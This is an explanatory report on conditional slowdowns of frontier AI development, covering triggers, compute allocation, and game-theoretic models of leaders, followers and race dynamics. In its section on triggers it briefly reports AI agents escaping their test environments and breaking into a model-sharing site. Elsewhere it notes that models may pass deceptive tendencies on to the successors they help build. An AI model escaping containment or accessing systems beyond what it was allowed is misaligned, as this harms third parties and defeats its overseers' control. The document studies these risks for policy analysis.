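# Conditional Slowdowns of Frontier AI and the Problem of Rivals Catching Up

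## What a conditional slowdown is and why followers matter

A conditional slowdown is a rule or promise under which the developers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems, slow or stop their work once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a test result, an amount of computing power, an accident or a competitor's action. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time. In late 2026, a few American companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are at the frontier, and Chinese companies are some months behind.

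The company or country at the frontier is the leader, and those behind it are followers. The distance between them is the lead, and its size can vary greatly depending on how it is measured. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China at a few months of research progress but about nine to one in computing power. The main difficulty with any slowdown is that followers need not slow down too. A leader that stops gives its safety researchers more time, but it also gives followers time to catch up.

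### What developers do with their computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, most of it from specialised chips in large data centres. A frontier developer uses some of its compute to answer customers' requests with finished models. Some goes to capability research, the experiments and training runs meant to make the next model able to do more. Most of the rest goes to safety research, which tests whether models pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment) and develops ways to detect and contain models that do not.

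At the end of 2025 OpenAI's machines drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and over that year the company split its compute about evenly between research and customers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic leaned further towards research in 2025, spending $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Most research compute goes into experiments. The final training run, the long computation that produces a model for release, took a small share of it at the three companies Epoch AI compared (OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax), so a rule that halts only final runs would leave most research running.

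Safety research gets far less compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development takes half of a company's compute, that is 3% of the total. The estimate covers only one company's own work in one week, and Anthropic expects such numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

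A company can slow down by pausing capability work for a time or by pacing it, which means continuing below full speed. One way to pace is a research compute cap, a limit on the share of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research, including safety. After the change, those shares are 19%, 51% and 11%. The extra sales to customers reduce the revenue lost by slowing down, but they do nothing to stop a follower with no cap from catching up.

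Extra safety compute could also come from the customers' share. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares this with taking it from capability research, using a mathematical model of one lab under a regulator. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, whereas taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up but also exposes the world for longer at each level of capability. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. On the model's baseline settings, early safety work using compute taken from customers lowers that to 51%. If the assumed chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. The model limits how long the regulator can delay a capability, so the comparison does not cover a pause of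 many years.

### Why AI that builds AI makes speed a safety question

Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI models to build more capable AI models. AI models already do part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase that May. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

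Models' research judgement lagged behind. Anthropic picked out moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since that summer, mainly because of its growing part in building its successors.

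Some safety work depends on people, who do not speed up as the models do. They have to read code, trace failures to their causes and judge whether test results are meaningful, and Anthropic has already found human code review to be a bottleneck. If each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, people can do less of this work between one level of capability and the next. Models may also pass on faults, such as a slight tendency to deceive, to the successors they help build.

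Economists who model slowdowns use the hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A slowdown means more months at each level of capability, and every month carries some hazard, so the total risk falls only if the safety work done in the extra time reduces the hazard enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

### Five kinds of trigger

A measured capability is the most direct trigger. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum writer ptd (2026) proposes that companies give a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Under a stricter kind of trigger, the if-then commitment, work stops or is restricted if a model has capability X, until safeguards Y are in place. Much depends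 on the threshold. By ptd's own account, forecasters expect AI to outdo top experts at nearly all office work at about 210, so the 205-point commitment would take effect very late.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A regulator can count chips and hours before anyone knows what the finished model can do, though the count is only a rough guide to the model's abilities. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes mandatory outside testing for models above such a threshold, with government power to block unsafe releases.

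Incidents can also force a halt. OpenAI paused training in 2026 after its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped their test environments. In one escape, they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score, but a halt that follows one comes only after something has gone wrong.

A fixed waiting period doesn't require anyone to show that a model is dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes the method but wants a longer period. Someone must still decide which models count as significantly stronger.

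The last kind of trigger is a rival's conduct. Anthropic expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But some company safety policies contain a rival clause, which lets the company relax a commitment because of what its competitors do.

Whatever triggers the slowdown, a workable rule also has to settle what ends it and who decides. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would also have the rule specify which safeguards it requires, which research inputs it limits and what outsiders must check. Developers have not even agreed on what counts as going slowly. Parrack defines pacing as doing research below its maximum speed, while Lifland defines it as delaying the date at which AI of a given capability exists. A company that spends less on research but finds a much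 more efficient training method may meet Parrack's definition but not Lifland's.

### One company, some, or everyone

A single company can slow down immediately without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic grants this but thinks a pause by one lab would achieve little, because it would change who the front-runner is without starting any wider deliberation.

Several companies or countries could slow down together. In the United States, companies would probably need the government's help, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they work. Nearly every major developer would also have to take part. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that almost as much risk remains if one defects. China is outside any such group so far. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call as fearmongering, though Singer expects that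 position could change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

If every frontier developer joins a slowdown and complies with it, no follower is free to race. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Much depends on the detection lag, the time between a rival breaking an agreement and the others noticing. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, thinks this problem defeats the idea. Amir considers the best version of the proposal to be a coordinated slowdown among the few actors able to build frontier systems, with agreed thresholds and checks, but doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm in Beijing. This objection would weaken if verification improved, which it may.

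Amodei's plan covers all three scopes in turn. Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company, which makes it possible to check later promises. Companies in democracies then agree on limits, and their governments try to negotiate terms with authoritarian states.

### The dilemma

Supporters of a slowdown argue that safety research is behind and needs time, while opponents worry that a less careful developer may use that time to take over the frontier. In a May 2026 essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued for widening the lead over Chinese labs. It thought the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped those labs from evading chip controls and copying American models. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness treats each month of lead as a margin of safety, because both sides abandon caution in a tight race.

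Racing to build that margin has a drawback. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but he still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that leads to set a good example also induces others to race, and that it could set the example from second place. Amodei accepts that setting an example from second place works to some extent, but less powerfully.

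The size of the problem fits on one line. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and stops, while the follower advances at the old frontier pace:

7 months of lead ÷ 1 month of progress per month = 7 months until the follower draws level.

If the leader works at half speed instead, the gap closes by half a month each month and lasts fourteen months. Real gaps can be shorter. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January.

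The calculation assumes that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's, but it often does. Capability spreads from leaders to followers in several ways, together called diffusion. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can also watch which ideas work and skip many of the costly experiments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would therefore slow China too, by leaving it less to distil or steal. If they are right, seven months is too low. But theft could also make seven months too high, because a follower that steals the leader's latest model could make up most of the lead overnight.

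If a follower that catches up is as careful as the leader, the leader loses money or national advantage, but the danger may be no greater. The argument against slowing down unilaterally holds only if the follower is less careful, by enough to cancel the benefit of the leader's extra safety work.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 debate

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not arrange it quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue. The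 letter addressed the follower problem by asking everyone to stop at once, but the labs went on training.

Amodei's September 2026 essay gives a reason to think the letter's request was premature. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about the rest of the letter, because the signatories also wanted regulators, auditors and the tracking of large pools of compute, none of which had to wait for stronger models.

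Lifland doubts that a year or two of slowdown is enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Both estimates are longer than a lead of a few months.

How much does a month of safety work lower the hazard, and how many such months can a leader take before a follower catches up? Does the follower also slow down when there is less to copy, and how careless is it once it catches up? Does a large lead in compute make up for a short lead in time? If several developers promise to slow down together, how soon would the others know if one did not?

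## One-shot game models: when a leader gains by stopping

In the simplest models of the follower problem, each side decides once how careful to be, without seeing the other's choice. These models leave out most of what happens in a real slowdown, but they show what must be true of the follower for a leader to gain by stopping.

### Caution that costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety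 0.4, which scores 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 60% instead of 20%.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between the teams if a rival wins safely. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.25 ahead. To draw level, the second team must choose a safety level 0.25 below the leader's. At enmity 1 losing is worth nothing to it, so it will undercut any leader whose safety level is above 0.25. At enmity 0.5 losing is worth half the leader's safety level, and the leader can go up to 0.5 before undercutting pays. In general:

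leader's safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A lead buys caution, and it buys more when the rivals could live with the leader's victory. Extra teams make a narrow gap at the top more likely, so they usually raise the danger. Knowledge raises it too. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
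|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against extra risk in every race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is nearly tied with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners. In some cases, extra teams can make the race safer. This can happen when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

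### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side wants to stop racing if the other stops, and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are stable. People who think a slowdown is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A treaty in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties to hold, while in a trust dilemma it mainly needs each side to be sure that the other will stop.

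Which game it is depends on the stakes. A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out the crossover. If the other side has stopped, racing pays only when

chance of success × value of winning > chance of disaster × cost of disaster.

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing against a side that has stopped is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses to a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing makes it riskier to trust the other side, but it does not make cheating more tempting. The nine-to-one ratio is the weak point, since a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning nearly as much as they dread disaster, as a commenter on the post notes.

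Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND paper *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries. Both race when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive, and cooperation can be stable when the perceived risk is larger. They assume that exactly one country will build the technology, so cooperation in their model means a more careful race, not a halt. Another RAND paper, Root’s *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds existential risk that accumulates over the race and also concludes that this risk could create conditions for cooperation.

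Some payoffs fit neither game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each earn 2 in a round when both are unsafe and only 1 when both are safe, so neither gains from mutual caution in that round. This pattern is called Deadlock. Over the whole race, though, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Mutual caution is better for both once the chance of ruin passes 13%.

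Remarks by company leaders are some evidence of which game they think they are in. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, which is how a player in a stag hunt would answer. Amodei said a mutual slowdown would be better for the world, which a player in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma could say.

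### The moratorium game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, put numbers on the choice between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose once. Five quantities decide what they get:

- Δ is the leader's advantage. It combines computing power, research progress and GDP in one number, so it is neither a lead in months nor a ratio of compute.
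- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.
- s is the safety level: 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of catastrophe, on the same scale, and both states bear it whoever causes it.

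If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 0.73 when Δ = σ. Racing against a state that has paused works like 0.15 of extra capability, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Take Δ = σ = 0.1. The leader wins 92% of the time if it alone races and 38% of the time if it alone pauses, because its lead of 0.1 is smaller than what the follower gains by racing. Each state's expected payoff is

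P(win) × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + P(lose) × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C].

With W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and C = 2, the payoffs are as follows, the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| **Leader races** | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

If the follower pauses, the leader does better by pausing too (a payoff of 0.73, against 0.51 for racing). But if the leader pauses, the follower does better by racing (0.34, against 0.27 for pausing). The leader anticipates this and races as well, which leaves both far worse off than if both had paused. Only the follower has the prisoner's dilemma incentive to race while the other side pauses.

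A higher cost of catastrophe changes this. For the same Δ, σ and W, each state prefers to pause once C reaches these values:

| | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 0.39 | 4.3 |
| **Follower** | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Below 2.8, both states race. Between 2.8 and 4.3, the game is a stag hunt, in which a mutual pause holds if both states trust it, but neither will pause first. Above 4.3, the leader stops no matter what the follower does, and the follower then prefers to stop too.

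A longer lead makes the leader more willing to stop alone and the follower less willing to join. At Δ = 0.2, the leader pauses against a racing follower once C reaches 1.4, but the follower joins only from 3.6. Between those values, a responsible leader pauses while the follower keeps racing, which is the outcome that opponents of a unilateral slowdown describe. Pausing is still in the leader's own interest, because it wins 62% of the time and avoids the disasters it would have caused itself.

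Two changes lower the threshold at which the follower prefers stopping to racing. If losing is less bad, with W at 0.7, the threshold at Δ = 0.1 drops from 2.8 to 1.7. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the threshold drops to 1.2, because racing changes the odds less.

Roussel and colleagues contrast their work with that of Armstrong and colleagues by letting the loss from catastrophe exceed the gain from victory. The two payoff scales are closer than this contrast suggests. If the moratorium game is rescaled so that catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 1, enmity equals W ÷ (1 + C), so increasing the loss from catastrophe is equivalent to lowering enmity.

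How the model defines a pause matters more. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, with complete safety and no penalty for the delay. The leader keeps its 73% chance of getting there first, so a moratorium looks good to it. If instead nobody builds anything during a mutual pause and both states get 0, as the forum post assumes, each state prefers to race while the other pauses until C passes 5.7. The leader is then as much of an obstacle to a moratorium as the follower.

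Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the new government safety institutes. But the polls are of Americans, and in the model the follower is the state that most needs persuading.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The payoffs are:

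first to deploy = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss from a disaster, I the investment needed to deploy, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares coming first with coming second.

Suppose V = 20, π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 8 and S = 0. The first to deploy expects −12 and the second −20, so being first is better by 8. If the disaster is ten times worse, the payoffs become −192 and −200, and being first is still better by 8. A player in this race deploys whenever V exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 35, or 260 with the larger disaster. Tan calls the range from 10 up to that higher threshold the suicide region, and it widens as the disaster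 gets worse.

The incentive to race grows if a player believes its own safety work is better than its rival's, because it then expects coming first to reduce the chance of disaster as well. With π at 0.8 for oneself and 0.7 for the rival, this adds 10 to the advantage of going first when D is 100, and 100 when D is 1,000. So players who believe this have more reason to hurry the worse they think a disaster would be. Tan finds this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified racing.

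An awkward implication for conditional slowdowns is that a serious accident would not slow the race in Tan's model, even if it convinced everyone that D is larger. In the moratorium game, however, an accident that raised C from 2 to 3 would turn a certain race into a stag hunt.

### The assumption that divides them

Tan's players compare being first with being second. The model has no outcome in which neither deploys, because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival accelerates by default. In the moratorium game, the rival may stop.

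The two models agree about a rival that is certain to race. Against a racing follower, the leader in the table above has an expected loss from catastrophe of 0.15C if it races and 0.09C if it pauses. Against a racing leader, the follower's expected loss is 0.15C if it races and 0.14C if it pauses. Because pausing barely reduces the follower's loss, it would pause alone only if C were above 13. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, its expected loss would be the same whether it raced or paused, which is Tan's result.

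If Tan's players had a third possible outcome, in which neither deploys and both get 0, the middle of the suicide region would be a stag hunt. With the numbers above, each player would wait if it knew the other would wait, because 0 is better than −12, and would rush if it thought the other would rush, because −12 is better than −20. Tan partly accepts this. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a player would take the disaster into account again. But monitoring could also show a follower that the leader is about to finish, and provoke a last-minute sprint.

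Tan therefore doubts that voluntary pauses will work and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One option is a liability of twice D, posted before deployment, but Tan admits nobody could pay it. Sharing the prize is more practical. With V, π and I as above, the players become as cautious as a planner would want once the second player's share reaches 42%, or 49% if D is 1,000.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tested a version of this by adding to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pledge by firms to donate part of any enormous profit. If firms pledge half and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 1 to 0.63, and the safety level at a lead of 0.25 rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Firms often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. It is doubtful whether a winner with that much power would pay.

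### How far a race goes before it stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far the frontier moves before two rivals stop. Two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard depends on how far the frontier has moved and ends when both firms have stopped, while profits from the technology already built continue.

They prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the frontier never passes a definite ceiling. The ceiling is where the hazard equals the rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it carried on alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. The frontier also always goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the start.

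Even if firms stop at the ceiling, disaster can be likely before they reach it. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's prize grows by 30% per unit of time, the firms also compete for shares of it, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by 40% per unit of time. The floor is at 1.9 units and the ceiling at 3.5. If the firms go to the ceiling, they face a 78% chance of disaster on the way. If they did not compete for shares, they would stop at 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster.

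Fudenberg and Koh next add a lag before firms detect that another has stopped. If the lag is long enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome alongside stopping. If it is short, the firms always stop, but they overshoot the ceiling by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the lag. Between firms that trust each other, the lag must be very long before racing becomes stable. In their main example, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, and the critical lag is 15 units.

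Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm may be either rational or a kind that never stops, and the average lag is two units. If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, both stopping and racing are stable. Above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk, even against a rival that will race until it sees the other stop. Faster detection can hurt in the middle range because a firm then loses less by waiting to see whether its rival has really stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

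Both results depend on the hazard ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if some risk remains for as long as the technology exists, only the growth of the risk restrains the firms. A uniformly higher risk then prolongs the race, since firms that already live with a large risk have less left to lose. Fudenberg and Koh also expect the ceiling to fail if a firm that has stopped can start again, as any real company could.

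### Testing the assumptions

A leader in the moratorium game makes one move, to pause or to race, so it cannot spend part of its lead on safety work and then resume. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game played over time, a pause would be rational until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues split the race into many rounds and let developers copy whoever does best. When a large prize is close and careless development is 1.5 times as fast as careful development, carelessness keeps spreading until the risk of a setback reaches 78%, even though everyone would be better off careful once the risk passes 33%. When the prize is far away and the earnings from each round matter more, careful developers mostly win out.

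The moratorium game assumes that both states put the same cost on catastrophe and that each knows this. If the leader puts the cost at 3 and the follower at 1, the follower races, and so does the leader once it realises that the follower will. What the players know about each other also matters. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when players know more about how capable their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that firms need to know whether a rival has stopped in order to stop themselves. A verification scheme that showed whether a rival had stopped, without revealing much about its capabilities, would therefore be better in both models.

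The moratorium game gives both racers a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a high enough C then favours stopping. If the leader's risk stays at 15% but the follower's is 30%, and the follower gains the extra speed that the model gives for taking less care, the leader does better by racing than by pausing at every value of C. The advantage of racing grows as C rises, because each race the leader wins replaces a 30% risk with a 15% one.

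In both the moratorium game and Tan's model, the first to succeed settles the outcome for everyone. But a follower might still build its own system after losing, and that system might fail. Winning would then protect the leader only if the leader could also stop the follower, so a careless follower would be a weaker reason to race.

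## Dynamic game models: leaders that wait and followers that race

A real developer can slow down, see what its rivals do and then speed up again. The states in the moratorium game move only once, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can't restart after they stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like. In this model, a leader can sometimes do better by slowing down and letting the follower catch up, provided that the follower then slows down too.

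### Capability, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). Its capability grows at that speed, and development costs nothing. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle at that moment.

Disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that stays constant or grows as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard comes from capability that already exists, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

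Until a disaster, each firm earns, per unit of time,

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. One of the paper's examples uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
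|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of safety progress, where a racing firm's speed is 1 | 0.5 |
| α | Gain in profit from own capability | 2 |
| β | Loss of profit from the rival's capability | 1 |
| r | Discount rate | 3 |

One unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. In the example, one unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%. At a discount rate of 3, the firm values profit due one time unit from now at only 5% of the same profit today. A company that discounts at 10% a year would value profit that little only if it were 30 years away. The example is therefore an illustration, and its lengths of time are meaningful only relative to one another.

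### A leader that lets itself be caught

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, each firm looks only at where the two firms and the threshold now stand:

- A firm that is behind always races.
- A firm that is ahead races to a point of its choosing, which may be where it already stands, and pauses there until the follower or the threshold catches up. If the threshold arrives first, the leader moves along with it at speed g while the follower closes the gap.
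- Firms that are level move at speed g along the threshold. If they are a little above it, both pause until it reaches them.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold at capability 0.2 and the follower is at 0.1. The leader moves at speed 0.5 and the follower at speed 1, so they are level after 0.2 time units, at capability 0.3. Until then, the leader's profit stays at 1.35 because the follower's progress cancels the gain from the leader's own, while the follower's profit rises from 1.00 to 1.35. After that, both move at the pace of safety, and both profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no risk of disaster.

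Catching up is therefore part of the cooperative outcome, and a follower that races towards a slowing leader may still be cooperating. It adds no danger as long as it stays below the threshold. It also has a reason to hurry, because a wider gap reduces what the leader gains by waiting and makes the leader more likely to race.

### Three ranges of danger

Whether firms follow this strategy depends on how dangerous a race would be. The hazard may grow during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. They then prove which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing only its own strategy.

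| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing |

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race instead of moving with safety. When the hazard is below this cut-off, the growth outweighs the danger, so both firms prefer to race even if they trust each other. At a hazard of 0.4, two such firms would choose a race that ends in disaster after 2.5 time units on average, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models labs competing for a prize, treats this neglected harm as a separate source of pressure to race,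 alongside impatience and the contest itself.

The upper cut-off applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount whether or not the leader slows, so by slowing, the leader gives up the full growth from its own capability, (1 − g)α. The distance between the cut-offs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which a race and a slowdown are both possible widens as the firms take more business from each other.

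At an effective hazard of 0.9, with the leader 0.1 ahead as before, the courses open to the firms are worth the following, per unit of each firm's profit at the start:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader waits, then both race | 0.3396 | 0.4282 |
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |

If the follower will race forever, the leader gets 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. The hazard in this example grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the chance of disaster within one time unit of racing is 80%. Waiting only postpones that danger by 0.2 time units and uses up the lead.

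If the follower will slow down once it catches up, waiting is worth 0.3699 to the leader, and the leader prefers it. The leader gains much less (7%) than the follower (36%), because the follower also erases its disadvantage. The follower was harder to persuade in the moratorium game, but here the leader is, because it has to give up its lead before it sees whether the follower slows down as agreed.

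Above the upper cut-off, a leader gains by slowing down even if the follower does not. At a constant hazard of 1.2, the leader's payoff is 0.3125 if it races and 0.3219 if it waits for the follower to catch up before racing. The benefit ends once the firms are level, because the rival's progress then sets the frontier and one firm slowing down no longer reduces the danger.

In the middle range, the theory does not determine whether firms race or pace. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on how people behave. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs for at least five rounds. An unsafe move gained 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful when the cap was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what the researchers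 had expected.

The opponent's behavior did matter. The odds that a player would move unsafely were nearly twice as high after the opponent had done so. Players who started unsafely also tended to continue that way. There is weaker evidence that leaders eased off and trailing players took more risks. In one regression, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just moved safely, but the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. All these results come from analyses the researchers added after their planned tests failed. The experiment is also a better test of how people respond to a rival than of how they respond to a shared danger, because the setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

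### Slowing down too late

The pacing strategy leads to a slowdown only from some starting points. When the firms are level and above the threshold, they compare waiting for safety with racing forever, and they race if they are more than a certain distance above the threshold. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.8, that distance is only 0.05, and a racing firm pulls that far ahead of the rising threshold in a tenth of a time unit. Even at a hazard of 3, three times the upper cut-off, the distance is only 0.16.

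Firms that pause above the threshold still face the hazard while they wait and also give up growth, so they benefit only if safety arrives soon. This is a problem for a slowdown triggered by a sign that capability has already outrun the safeguards. Profit-seeking firms that would have kept pace with safety if they had started on time may refuse to stop once they are past the threshold.

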